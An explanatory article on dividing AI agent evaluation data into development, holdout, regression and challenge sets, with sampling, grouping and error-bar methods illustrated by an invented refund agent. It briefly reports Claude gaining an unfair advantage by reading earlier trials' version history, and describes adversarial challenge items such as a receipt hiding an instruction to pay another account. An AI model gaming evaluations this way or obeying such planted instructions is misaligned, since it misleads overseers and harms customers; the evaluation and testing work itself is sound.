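# Splitting agent evaluation data into development, holdout, regression and challenge sets, and reporting each separately

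## The four sets and the question each one answers

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps, calling tools and acting on the results. Companies use agents for software repair, web research and customer support. Before a team releases an agent, or a new version of one, it usually runs an evaluation, or eval, which tests the agent on a collection of tasks with known criteria for success. Teams can keep these tasks in a single set, but a more careful practice is to divide them into development, holdout, regression and challenge sets and report the result on each separately. They do this because they want to answer four different questions, and tasks that are good for answering one are mostly bad for answering the others.

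### What a team tests

Suppose an online shop has built an agent that handles refunds. (The shop and its figures are invented.) The agent consists of a language model and a harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that surround the model and enable it to act. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, points out that a test of an agent always tests the model and harness together. So the shop needs to test the agent again after adding a sentence to its prompt, just as it would after changing the model.

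An item is one test case, consisting of a task, the agent's starting environment, and the criteria for success. One item for the refund agent might be a message from a customer whose kettle arrived cracked, along with a copy of the shop's order database and its refund policy. The agent succeeds if it checks the customer's identity before issuing the refund, and the database ends up with one refund, of the right amount, to the card used to buy the kettle. A trial is one attempt by the agent at one item.

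A grader, which can be code, a second model or a person, then decides whether the trial passed. Code can check the database, which is safer than trusting the agent's closing message, since an agent can report a refund that never happened. A model or a person can judge whether the agent explained its decision clearly. Graders make mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher then found faults that included ambiguous tasks and a grader that rejected the answer 96.12 because it expected 96.124991 and further digits. After repairs the score was 95%, but the team had also switched to a less restrictive harness, so the grader and the ambiguous tasks do not account for the whole increase.

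The pass rate is the share of trials that pass. It means little without the name of the set and the number of items used to calculate it.

An agent that passes an item one day may fail it the next, even if nobody has changed the agent or the item. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives several reasons. The model samples each action from a range of likely ones, so its choices vary. Each step also depends on the steps before it, so in a fifty-step task a slight difference at step 2 can grow into a different outcome. Tools such as web searches and outside services may also return different results each time.

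A single trial is a poor measure of an agent's reliability. If an agent passes an item 75% of the time, Anthropic calculates that its chance of passing three trials in a row is about 42% (0.75³). Its chance of passing ten in a row is under 6%, while its chance of passing at least one in three is about 98% (1 − 0.25³). For refunds, the chance of passing every time matters more, since a customer does not send the same request three times and keep the best reply.

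These calculations assume that the trials are independent, so each trial needs a clean copy of the starting environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the version history left by earlier trials. Roitman suggests running a task 10 to 50 times and setting a threshold for the share of runs that must succeed.

### Four questions, four sets

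The shop's engineers first need to know what to fix, and they use the development set to find out. It contains items that they may open, debug and tune against. For example, an engineer reads the record of a failed trial, finds that the agent counted the return period from the order date instead of the delivery date, rewrites the prompt and runs the item again. The refund agent's development set has 300 items drawn from ordinary traffic, meaning the requests that the agent receives in normal use, in their natural proportions.

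After a few weeks of this work, the pass rate on those 300 items will have gone up. Part of the rise is real improvement, but part may be overfitting, a gain on the items used for tuning that does not carry over to new ones. The team cannot tell the two apart with the development set, so it needs a holdout set to answer its second question, how the agent will do on new cases. The holdout set comes from the same source as the development set, but nobody reads it or tunes against it. The shop drew 900 requests from ordinary traffic and put 600 of them into the holdout. The holdout got the larger share because it is used only to measure the pass rate, and a pass rate based on more items is less noisy.

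The estimate is good only as long as there is no leakage, that is, as long as no information about the holdout items reaches the people, prompts, optimizers or models under test. (An optimizer is a program that rewrites an agent's prompts or code automatically in search of a higher score.)

The third question is whether a change broke anything. To answer it, the team reruns the regression set after every change. The set holds 200 items that the agent has already handled correctly, so the pass rate should be close to 100%, and a high rate doesn't show that the agent has improved.

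The challenge set answers the last question, which is where the agent fails under difficulty or attack. The team chooses or writes items that are hard, rare or adversarial, because ordinary traffic contains few hard cases and may contain no attacks. Half of the refund agent's 200 challenge items are rare but legitimate, such as an order paid partly by gift voucher and partly by a card that has since expired. The other 100 are attempts to make the agent misbehave, which come from a user, a document or a tool's output. In one, a customer poses as somebody else. In another, a customer uploads a receipt with an instruction in small print to pay a different account.

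That makes 1,300 items in all.

| | Development | Holdout | Regression | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What should we fix? | How will the agent do on new cases? | Did we break anything? | Where does the agent fail under difficulty or attack? |
| Source of items | Sample of ordinary traffic | The same sample | Cases the agent already handles correctly | Hard, rare or adversarial cases, found or written on purpose |
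| Refund agent | 300 items | 600 items | 200 items | 200 items (100 rare but legitimate, 100 adversarial) |
| Who may read the items | The whole team and any optimizer | Nobody, once the success criteria are final | The whole team | The whole team, to study failures |
| How often they run | Many times a day during tuning | Rarely, for a version that may ship | After every change | Before a release, and after a change of model or safeguards |
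| Expected pass rate | Rises with tuning, often above the holdout | Close to the rate in ordinary use | Close to 100% | Low at first |
| Wrong use of the result | Forecasting performance on new cases | Finding things to fix | Claiming that the agent is good | Estimating how often the agent fails in ordinary use |

The frequencies in the table are working conventions, and a team whose trials are inexpensive may run every set more often except the holdout. The other rows follow from how the items got into each set. If the refund agent scored 85% on the regression set, that would be alarming because it would be failing the equivalent of 30 out of 200 items it used to handle. The same score on the holdout would suggest that about one customer in seven gets the wrong treatment, while on the challenge set it might be the team's best result so far.

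A very low score on the challenge set also needs checking. Anthropic warns that when a capable model fails an item every time over many trials, a broken item is the more likely explanation. It recommends writing a reference solution for each task to prove that the task can be solved.

### Where the sets come from

The development and holdout sets are based on how machine learning practitioners divide their data. They use a training set to fit a model's parameters, a validation set to compare candidate models, and a test set, untouched until the end, to estimate how well the chosen model will perform. The test set is necessary because choosing among candidates is also a kind of fitting. When someone picks the best of fifty models on a validation set, that model's score on the set is partly due to luck. Teams that build agents often train nothing, but their edits to prompts and code play the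 same role as training, and a single development set can serve as both the training set and the validation set.

Software engineers have long used regression testing: they rerun their existing tests after each change, and when they fix a bug they add a test that would expose it again, because a fix in one place often breaks something elsewhere. When such a test fails on ordinary software, either the change was faulty or the test is out of date. An agent can also fail a test by chance. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026), which is about cheaper ways to retest coding agents, starts with reruns of an unchanged agent. It then covers a new model or configuration, and finally a different framework, a change so large that records of the old agent's behaviour may no longer predict the new agent's.

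Challenge sets come from machine translation. In *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017) wrote 108 short English sentences that French has to express with a different structure. For example, "John misses Mary" becomes "Mary manque à John", with the two names swapped. Three bilingual speakers answered yes or no to whether each translation handled the particular difficulty its sentence was testing. The best of four systems, Google's, succeeded on 68% of the sentences.

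Differences on the challenge set did not match differences in BLEU, the usual automatic score, which measures how far a translation shares its word sequences with a reference translation. Two older systems were 2.3 BLEU points apart on an ordinary test set but only one percentage point apart on the challenge set. A newer neural system was within 0.4 BLEU points of the better of these two, but 21 percentage points ahead of it on the challenge set. Four systems and 108 sentences are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that an average over ordinary text can hide a large difference in what systems can do.

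Isabelle and colleagues wrote that a random sample of real text is still necessary for predicting performance on new text. Isabelle and Kuhn (2018), in *A Challenge Set for French --> English Machine Translation*, repeated that the method supplements average scores rather than replacing them. They also had to write new sentences for the opposite direction, because translating out of French poses different difficulties from translating into it. A challenge set is specific to its task, so the refund agent's 200 items would be of little use for testing a booking agent.

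### Other names, and fewer sets

The four names are not standard. Anthropic, for example, divides evals into capability evals and regression evals. Capability evals measure what an agent can do well, and they start at a low pass rate so that the team has room to improve. Regression evals check that the agent still does what it used to do, and capability tasks can "graduate" into them once the agent passes reliably. Descript, a company whose agent edits video, keeps a separate suite for each kind. A capability eval is difficult like a challenge set and used like a development set. Neither kind is a holdout set, since a team could fill both with items it has read and tuned against.

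"Golden" usually means a trusted reference of some sort. Roitman writes of regression testing with golden trajectories, where a trajectory is the record of an agent's steps. Roitman adds elsewhere that replaying a recorded trajectory only checks whether the agent takes the same path again, which is weaker assurance than checking that it still succeeds. In *Soei* (2026), a proposal for auditing coding agents, a golden harness is an entire test environment in which a team can replay and compare runs to measure how good an agent is and check whether an upgrade made it worse.

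The term "validation set" causes more confusion. *Strategist* (2026), which describes a system that improves its own reasoning strategies over repeated rounds, also divides its data into four sets, but they are different from the four here. The system sees its training items in full, sees only total scores on the validation items, and never sees the hidden items. Results on the validation and hidden items both help to select the final strategy, and the test items supply the published score. These sets range from development to holdout, and none is a regression or challenge set. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) uses only two terms for the same distinction, "in-loop" and "held-out". Readers of a validation score therefore need to know who had seen the items and whether anyone used the result to make a choice.

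Even the term "challenge set" is used inconsistently. *Agentic4PDM* (2026), on agents that diagnose faults in industrial machines, describes two challenge sets. One contains the cases that a baseline system gets most wrong. The other covers representative conditions to save on costly trials, so it does not fit the definition in the table above. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a dataset for testing automated judges of computer-use agents, sorts items by measured difficulty but does not use the term. It sets aside 162 recordings for writing prompts and has three models judge each of the rest eight times. The main set contains the items on which at most 18 of the 24 judgments are right, and a "simple" set contains the others.

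Many collections have fewer than four sets. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) listed several public agent benchmarks, including TaskBench and LLF-Bench, that had no holdout set and no stated plan to create one. Sometimes there is a good reason to use fewer sets. *VeRO* (2026), a benchmark on which agents try to improve other agents, leaves two of its five tasks without the usual three-way split. For one of them, the question set GAIA, only 137 suitable items were available for tuning, and dividing those three ways would have left groups so small that a single item could sway the score. *VeRO* tunes on 50 of them and uses GAIA's 87 public "validation" items as its holdout.

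## Assigning items to the sets

A team can spoil a holdout set before the agent attempts any of its items. If the items are not a fair sample of the agent's work, or if the development set contains near copies of them, the pass rate will be wrong however carefully the team runs the trials. The team can mostly avoid these problems by sampling first, then cleaning, grouping and dividing the items, and reading them only afterwards.

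### From the traffic log to a fixed list

The refund shop draws items at random from its log of every request over a recent period. Engineers who choose items by hand tend to pick the ones they remember, which are mostly angry customers and odd cases. A random draw also includes routine requests, in roughly the proportion they arrive. The period has to be long enough to cover ordinary variation, because a sample from the first week of January would consist largely of requests to return Christmas presents. The shop also saves the order database and refund policy as they stood when each customer wrote, because the agent will need both.

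Next the shop removes near-duplicates, meaning extra records of the same event, such as a message the customer sent twice or a forwarded email logged beside the original. It keeps separate requests that are merely alike. If one customer in twelve asks where a refund is, deleting all but one of those messages would make a common request look rare. The shop replaces each deleted copy with a randomly drawn request, so it still has 900 requests.

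Some copies are hard to find. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a collection of Polish texts from before 1918, compares documents by their five-word sequences. A first pass looked for pairs with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8 (the number of sequences two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either). The builders then measured containment, the share of a held-out document's sequences that occur anywhere in the training texts. Containment was 0.9 or more for 51 of 2,944 held-out documents. These were newspaper issues that a library had filed under two neighbouring identifiers, and books that two libraries had scanned. The builders moved every document at 0.5 or above to the training side and repeated the measurement until none remained at that level, which removed 180 documents from the held-out set. Containment also catches a short text inside a longer one, such as a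 complaint in a support log that the customer quotes in a later email.

The shop then groups requests that share a customer or an order and assigns the whole group to one set. It does this using only the identifiers, before anyone has read the messages. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026), on an agent that moves database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL, describes a simple method of shuffling the groups with a recorded random seed, then giving each one to the set furthest below its planned size. The shop's planned sizes are 600 for the holdout set and 300 for the development set.

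Someone has to read the holdout items once to write the success criteria and check that each task has a solution. That person should not be working on the agent. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about business data. Its developers found phrases in the agent that could only have come from the holdout items. They deleted the phrases before the test but still declined to call the holdout clean.

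The shop fills the regression and challenge sets only at this point. It doesn't need to draw their items at random, but it does need to check them against the holdout. If a promising regression item concerns an order already in the holdout, the shop leaves it out.

The last step is to record every assignment in a list under version control, with the item's identifier, group and set, and the date. *EMMA* (2026), on a system that composes workflows for several agents, generates its split once and loads it through a program that checks a fingerprint of the data, a short code that changes if the data change. If the fingerprint does not match, the program does not run. Such a check would keep last month's holdout items out of the shop's development set this month if somebody regenerated the split with a new seed. A later request from a customer already on the list goes to the same set as that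 customer's earlier ones. If the shop corrects or drops an item, it issues a new version of the list, and it compares pass rates across versions only after rerunning the older agent.

### Why related items stay together

Suppose a customer fills in a shop's web form on Monday: "My kettle arrived cracked, can I get my money back?" Nobody replies, so on Thursday she writes in the chat: "Got this kettle last week and there's a split down one side. I want a refund." The order number will link the two messages, but a comparison of wording will not, because they have no five-word sequence in common.

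If items are split individually, Monday's message could end up in the development set and Thursday's in the holdout set. An engineer reads Monday's message, sees that the agent refused the refund because the policy excludes opened kitchen appliances, and adds a line about damaged kettles to the prompt. The agent then handles Thursday's message correctly too. The holdout score includes this as a success on a new case, although the engineer has in effect already worked on it.

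A few such pairs do little harm. If a tenth of the 600 holdout items were paired with development items, and tuning raised the score on those from 85% to 100% while the rest stayed at 85%, the overall holdout score would be 86.5%. But real collections can contain far more pairs. In the original split of the database-migration data, 264 of 367 test items (72%) had the same PostgreSQL target as an item in another part of the split. After the developers regrouped the data by target, none did.

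A team can also overlook how items are related even when it is trying to keep the sets separate. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) used mathematics templates at three levels of difficulty, all derived from the same 100 school questions. Its first analysis split the templates separately within each level, so no template was on both sides, but templates derived from the same question could be. The pilot part of each split drew on roughly 35 original questions, and across 20 splits, 28 to 37 of these also appeared in the held-out part in templates from another level.

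How much this raises a score varies widely. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) tested models that sort purchases into categories, and compared a random split with one that kept identical item descriptions on the same side. In all 24 comparisons of trained models that used the words of the description, scores were 0.8 to 8.6 points higher with the random split. DistilBERT, a small neural language model, scored 43.8% with the random split and 40.4% with the grouped one on one set of purchase records, and 87.1% and 83.0% on another. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), which studied how to detect false answers from language models, found a much smaller effect with questions about scientists. One detector scored 0.917 when questions about the same person could fall on both sides and 0.908 when they were kept together, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

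Repeated trials of one item are related too. *GRADE* (2026) trained predictive models on records of agent runs and at first split the data by run, so two runs of the same task could fall on opposite sides of the split. When the researchers kept all runs of each task on the same side, their method's gain was no longer established on one collection and shrank to about 60% of its original size on another.

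A team cannot know beforehand whether its data will follow the pattern seen with the scientists or with the agent runs. Grouping by an identifier takes little work, so it makes sense to do it by default.

### How wide to draw a group

A team can group items by customer, source document, task template, website or a combination of these. Combining criteria makes groups grow quickly, because items can be linked indirectly. If one item shares a customer with a second and the second shares a document with a third, all three belong in one group. When the developers of the migration agent grouped by both PostgreSQL target and documentation family, 1,754 of their 1,833 pairs (96%) fell into a single group that could not be divided among the sets. Grouping by target alone gave 664 groups, the largest with 51 pairs, but documentation families were still split across sets.

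Splitting a small collection by group can also leave a set without some types of request. The business-data agent's evaluation was split by template family, and all 16 ambiguous questions in the test set came from two families. Both asked about a concept that the business had not defined. The families with two competing definitions were all in other sets, so the test never exercised the agent's main method for handling ambiguity. A team can reduce this risk by sorting the groups by type of request and drawing from each type separately. It should at least count the types in each set before it freezes the list, because a later redraw may look as if the team chose the split it liked.

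The choice of group depends on what will be new when the agent is in use. The shop's future customers will be new, but some will also have cracked kettles, so grouping by customer or order fits. Putting every cracked kettle on one side of the split would make the test harder than the job. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* offers some evidence on this point. It tested DistilBERT on later purchases, which repeat some earlier descriptions, as real purchases do. On one set of records, the score was 84.9%, between 87.1% with the random split and 83.0% with the grouped split. On the other set, it was 40.4%, the same as with the grouped split.

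Invented items need more caution. If the shop generates fifty refund requests from one template by changing the product and the number of days, all fifty form one group and belong in the same set. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), which tests whether AI tutors give in to mistaken students, uses several variants of each conversational trap. Because the variants in a family share the same core, it keeps each family together, assigning 18 families per domain to development and 42 to the test.

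### What to hold out for a broader claim

The shop's holdout comes from the same log as its development set, so a good result is evidence that the agent can handle more requests of the same sort, but not that it can handle warranty claims. *AI Agents That Matter* sets out four levels of generality and argues that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the holdout should differ from the development items. The last column of the table gives the paper's count of agent benchmarks with a suitable holdout in 2024.

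| Claim | What to hold out | Example for the refund agent | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handles more cases of the same sort | Samples from the same source | Other requests from the same log | 1 of 1 |
| Still does the task when conditions change | Shifted samples | Refund requests after a change of policy or order system | 3 of 6 |
| Does any task in its domain | Whole tasks | Exchanges and warranty claims | 1 of 8 |
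| Works in any domain | Whole domains | Hotel bookings | 0 of 2 |

Of the 17 benchmarks in the survey, seven had no holdout, not even a planned one. Only five of the other ten had one at the right level, even though the researchers counted stated plans to create a suitable holdout. In many cases they had to guess the intended level because the benchmark's documentation was unclear.

Their main example was STeP, then the top agent on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of websites such as Reddit and GitLab. STeP scored 35.8%, more than double the score of the best agent in the original WebArena paper. Its developers had written policies for the specific tasks in the benchmark. For example, to open a Reddit user's profile, the agent added "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address. That works until the site changes its addresses, and it doesn't help on a site the developers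 have never seen.

STeP's developers designed it to combine fixed policies for tasks they knew in advance, and *AI Agents That Matter* accepts that the design made sense for that purpose. But WebArena had no unseen tasks or websites, so its leaderboard could not distinguish such an agent from one that could navigate the web in general. The paper predicts that STeP would score drastically lower on new sites, which is plausible, but it did not test this. The 35.8% score is also uncertain because the evaluation marked some failed tasks as successes.

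Agent benchmarks have changed since that survey. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that benchmarks commonly have a public set for quick experiments and a private set with restricted access. *DoGBench* (2026), on agents that write software documentation, released 175 development items and kept the grading criteria for another 117 private. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests agents for discrimination, has a public development set and an unpublished holdout.

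Keeping a holdout private protects it from being memorised but does not make it more general. *DoGBench* balanced its random split by software repository, so a good score is better evidence of performance on new tasks in familiar repositories than on tasks in unfamiliar ones. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) generated fresh held-out cases from a private seed, and all three agents scored at least as high on them as on the public cases, which is some evidence against memorisation. But the fresh cases belonged to the same families as the public ones, so the result does not show how the agents would perform on unfamiliar tasks.

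Some recent work holds out whole task types or domains as well as individual items. *GRASP* (2026), on agents that write and revise their own skills, reserves two of its ten types of medical-record task for a separate test. It splits each of the other eight types into 12 items for development, 10 for validation and 8 for an ordinary test. Only two of its seven benchmarks have a test of unseen types. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) tests on 498 tasks of the nine kinds used in training, 775 that include eight unseen kinds, and 547 from online shopping, a domain not used in training. The 775 tasks also come with distracting extra tools, so a low score on them could be due to the unfamiliar tasks or to the extra tools.

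A benchmark can also split its items at different levels for different kinds of task. *CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well language models can improve an agent, does this. For tasks that involve operating phone and web apps, it keeps the three variants of each scene in the same set, so the test scenes are new. For software repair, it gives each set a balanced mix of repositories, so the test covers new faults in familiar projects. WebArena still leaves some users to make their own split. *EnvHarness* (2026) trains on 20 tasks from each WebArena sub-domain and evaluates on the rest, so this split would still not reveal an agent whose policies worked only on the known sites.

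The refund shop should decide what it wants the pass rate to measure before drawing the sample. If it plans to let the agent handle warranty claims next year, it can hold some back as a separate test and report the result under its own name. It should not mix them into the 600, because the pass rate would then describe neither this year's traffic nor next year's.

### How many items each set needs

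The 600 holdout items are a sample, and another 600 from the same log would give a slightly different pass rate. The standard error measures how much the rate varies from sample to sample. For items that either pass or fail, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of items. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the pass rate. About 95 out of 100 such samples would give an interval that contains the true rate.

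At a pass rate of 85%, 600 items give a standard error of 1.46 points and a margin of about 2.9. With 300 items the margin is about 4.0. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of items, halving it takes four times as many items.

The formula assumes that the items are independent, which grouped items are not. If an agent misreads a customer's account, it may fail all of that customer's requests. For groups of equal size, survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance (the square of the standard error) by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within it. For groups of 4 with a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9. The margin grows by a factor of √1.9, or about 1.38, and 600 items carry about as much information as 316 independent ones.

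| Items | Margin at 85%, independent items | Margin at 85%, groups of 4, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±9.9 points | ±13.6 points |
| 120 | ±6.4 | ±8.8 |
| 300 | ±4.0 | ±5.6 |
| 600 | ±2.9 | ±3.9 |
| 2,400 | ±1.4 | ±2.0 |

Real groups differ in size, so *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation from the results. For every pair of items in the same group, the method multiplies the two items' deviations from the average score. It sums these products, divides by n² and adds the result to the ordinary variance. The products are mostly positive when items in a group tend to pass or fail together, which increases the standard error, and they roughly cancel when the items are unrelated.

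Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for three sets of questions. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. On MGSM, which asks each of 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, it was 1.88. With ten items per group, that implies a correlation of about 0.28, so the 0.3 in the table is realistic, though a team should calculate its own. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for analysing evaluations, includes clustered errors.

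Running more trials helps less than adding items. Four trials on each of 300 items give 1,200 results but still cover only 300 requests, and treating those results as independent would make the error look too small. Averaging the trials for each item and calculating the error from the 300 averages avoids this. In Miller's example, where the items' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, running two trials per item instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and running four cuts it by half. No number of trials can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which items were sampled.

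A release decision usually depends on the difference between two versions. When both versions attempt the same items, Miller advises calculating the difference item by item, because differences in item difficulty then cancel out. Suppose both versions of the refund agent pass about 85% of the holdout and give different results on 10% of the items. Treating the two pass rates as unrelated gives a margin of error of about 4.0 points on their difference, while comparing item by item reduces it to about 2.5 points.

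The same reasoning gives the smallest difference a set can detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it is about 2.8 × √(v/n), where v is the variance of the item-by-item differences and n is the number of items. With v at 0.10, this is 3.6 points for 600 items and 5.1 for 300. Miller's example, with a variance of 1/9, needs 969 questions to detect a difference of three points, and he suggests at least 1,000 for new evaluations. By the same formula, the shop's holdout is large enough to catch a drop of four or five points but too small to choose between versions that are two points apart.

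Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, describes tuning on a much smaller set. The system was a panel of three model graders that judged whether evidence supported a claim. It was not an agent, but the tuning problem is the same. Ji used an optimizer to rewrite the graders' prompts and tested the results on 24 development examples. Two versions tied at 16 out of 24, one more than the original prompts. On 120 held-out examples, one of them scored 59.17% and the other 50.83%, below the original prompts' 53.33%.

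At a score of 16 out of 24, the margin of error is about 19 points either way, so there were too few development examples to separate the two versions. Even 120 examples leave doubt about the better version. Repeated runs of the original prompts varied by about 3.3 points, and the better version's gain over them is not statistically significant after correcting for the seven alternatives tested. Ji therefore calls the result exploratory.

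These margins do not apply to the regression and challenge sets, because their items are not a random sample of what customers send. The size of each set depends on how many separate behaviours the team needs to cover and, for the regression set, on how many items the team can run after every change.

### Starting with fifty items

Many teams have far fewer than 900 items. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, and argues that small samples are enough early on, when each change to the agent often has a large effect. This is good advice for a development set, but these tasks can't serve as a holdout, because they overrepresent cases the agent gets wrong and the team has read all of them.

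Such a team should first reserve a holdout, even if it does not yet have the resources to use one. Most of the work on an item is building its environment and writing its success criteria. Drawing 200 request numbers at random, saving the data behind them and marking them as reserved in the list takes an afternoon. The criteria can wait until a release depends on the result, but the team should reserve the items now, because an item that developers have already read is no longer held out.

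The choice is harder if the team will only ever have 50 randomly drawn items. Putting 30 of them in the holdout gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points at an 85% pass rate. That is enough to expose a prompt that passes 19 of the 20 development items and only 18 of the 30 holdout items, but not to distinguish 85% from 80%. The alternative is to tune on all 50 and make no claim about new cases. That is reasonable for a prototype if a staff member approves every refund, but hard to justify once the agent pays refunds without approval. *VeRO* had 198 items for one task, kept 100 for the final test and tuned on the other 98. It had no validation set, so it chose the best version on the same items it had tuned on, and it acknowledges the risk of overfitting.

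With so few items, the usual formula for the margin of error can also mislead. If the agent passes 25 out of 25, the margin is zero. The Wilson interval, which *AgentFairBench* uses for its rates, is safer with small samples and here puts the pass rate between 87% and 100%.

The regression and challenge sets can mostly wait. Development items that the agent now passes reliably can serve as a first regression set, as long as the team doesn't also count them as evidence of how the agent handles new cases. A full challenge set takes time to write, but an agent with access to money should have five or ten challenge items from the start, covering failures that would be serious even once, such as sending a refund to an impostor.

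## Tuning on the development set and checking on the holdout

Tuning nearly always raises the pass rate on the development set, and the holdout measures how much of that gain carries over to new requests. Published tests suggest that much of it often doesn't. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied harness evolution, in which an optimizer revises an agent's whole harness over many rounds. They excluded ALFWorld, a simulated household where the same shortcuts work on both the tuning and held-out tasks. In 13 of the 15 other cases with a clear gain on the tuning tasks, the gain on held-out tasks was smaller, and in 8 it was less than half as large. In 4 cases the tuned agent did worse than the original on new tasks.

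Tuning can fit an agent to particular items when developers add rules that address only one failure, copy answers into the prompt, or keep a version that scored well by luck.

### Rules written for a single failure

Suppose that in one development set item, the refund agent turns down a customer who wants to return a pair of boots because the return period has run out, although a courier strike delayed the parcel and the customer has had the boots for only a week. An engineer can tell the agent to count the days from delivery, which is right for every order. She can also write "if the customer mentions a strike, approve the refund". The item passes either way, so both edits get the same score on the development set. But the strike rule doesn't help a customer whose parcel was delayed by snow, and it refunds a customer who mentions the strike after wearing the boots for three months.

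*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents learn general lessons from their own failures. Each agent worked through a stream of tasks that its language model had already failed three times out of three. After a failed attempt, the agent reviewed what it had done and recorded a lesson in a memory, a skills document or the harness, depending on the method. The agents saw no scores, explanations or correct answers, and they did not learn from their occasional successes. Each agent retried the failed task with its new notes, and the researchers periodically froze the notes and tested the agent on a fixed set of unseen tasks.

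The agents later solved some of the tasks they had failed, but they barely improved on unseen tasks, and some got worse. A longer run of 800 household tasks did not change this.

The researchers read the notes and found the wrong cause given in a quarter to a half of all updates, depending on the model, method and type of task. A fifth to a third of updates left out the conditions under which a lesson applied. For example, "go back before a new search" had become "always go back from a results page". Another note was an instruction to stop troubleshooting and escalate after three failed explanations, even if the agent had not yet tried every repair.

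The researchers kept only the notes they had checked and found correct, and tested five combinations of model, method and environment. The agents repaired slightly more of their original failures in all five, but in four of them the final score on unseen tasks was no better than with no notes. The correct notes, such as a note that a particular parcel was late, were tied to the steps and circumstances of the task they came from.

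These conditions were harsh because a development team normally has a grader's verdicts and plenty of successful trials, so Zhao and colleagues relaxed them for one model, Qwen3.5-27B. Showing it the official verdicts on its failures helped a little on unseen tasks. Learning from successful attempts helped much more, probably because a success shows a whole working procedure, which the agent would have to guess from a failure. An engineer who tunes the refund agent has a similar reason to read passing trials alongside failing ones. A proposed rule is too broad if it would have changed the outcome of trials that were already correct.

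*MAGE* (Singh, 2026) reports a much worse failure. Singh tuned a prompt on 30 arithmetic problems, and its accuracy on 50 test problems fell from 62.4% to 34.0%. Singh's explanation, that a few similar failures among the 30 pushed the prompt towards a narrow strategy, is plausible but poorly supported. The starting prompt solved only about a third of the training problems, against 62.4% of the test problems, so the two sets were not equally hard. Singh also used a home-made version of the optimizer and, for these tests, an old model, GPT-4o mini.

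### Answers copied into the prompt

An optimizer that reads the development items can write their answers into the prompt. For example, it might add a line to the refund agent's prompt saying that the correct refund for a certain order is £34.99. The line would make the agent pass one development item but would be useless for any other order.

This happened on a large scale when Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, tuned an agent that searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes reports with citations. The agent has one prompt for planning and another for research. In the optimizer, GEPA, a language model reads full records of attempts and written feedback on them, then rewrites one of the prompts.

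GEPA learned from 24 tasks and chose the best version by its score on another 24, the validation tasks. The researchers then tested that version on 500 more. No topic appeared in more than one of the three sets. The reward for each task ranged from 0 to 1. A wrong answer earned 0, and the reward for a right answer depended on whether each cited page existed, was relevant and supported the claim.

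| Tasks | Starting prompts | Winning prompts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 validation tasks, used to choose the winner | 0.672 | 0.874 | 0.20 |
| 500 held-out tasks | 0.702 | 0.781 | 0.08 |
| 24 training tasks, scored again after tuning | 0.695 | 0.784 | 0.09 |
| 96 new questions on the training topics | 0.593 | 0.705 | 0.11 |

The held-out gain is real, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.051 to 0.107, but a team that reported only the validation result would have claimed a gain about 2.6 times as large. Two more runs of the optimizer from different random seeds gave held-out gains of 0.130 and 0.112.

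The winning prompts contained sections listing training questions with their exact answers and source addresses. These sections made up 52% of the words in the planning prompt and 39% in the research prompt. They are a plausible cause of the inflated validation score.

Lumer and colleagues tested that explanation, and the last two rows of the table give the results. Without further tuning, they ran the starting and winning prompts on the 24 training questions, where a memorised answer should help most. If the answer key had produced the validation gain, the gain here should have been close to 0.20. It was 0.09, about the same as on unfamiliar topics. The agent passed the correctness check on 92% of the 24 questions with either set of prompts. On the 96 new questions, the gain was smaller for topics in the answer key (0.071) than for the other training topics (0.154).

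The design of the split supports the same conclusion. The validation questions covered different topics from the training questions, so answers to the training questions could hardly have raised the validation score. The answer key was also of little use, because the agent already found most of the answers and was losing points on its citations. Some of the memorised answers did not match the official ones.

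The evidence that the key was useless is weaker than the evidence that it did not inflate the validation score. Each of the 24 training questions was run only once. The researchers also removed the memorised material from the winning prompts and tested them on 100 held-out tasks, where the gain fell from 0.083 to 0.047. The confidence interval for the 0.036 difference is −0.021 to 0.096, so the deletion may have had no effect or may have eliminated a good part of the improvement. The deletion also removed two worked citation examples. The remaining rules were ones anyone could have written by hand, such as putting the answer first and giving each claim its own citation.

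Copied answers could do more damage in the refund shop. The grader there checks the amount and the account, so a memorised amount would earn full marks on a development item. Lumer and colleagues expect more memorisation in narrow fields where the same names and facts recur, and say that a memorised answer keeps scoring well until the fact behind it changes. If the optimizer wrote down the price of a popular kettle, the agent would refund the wrong amount after the next price rise.

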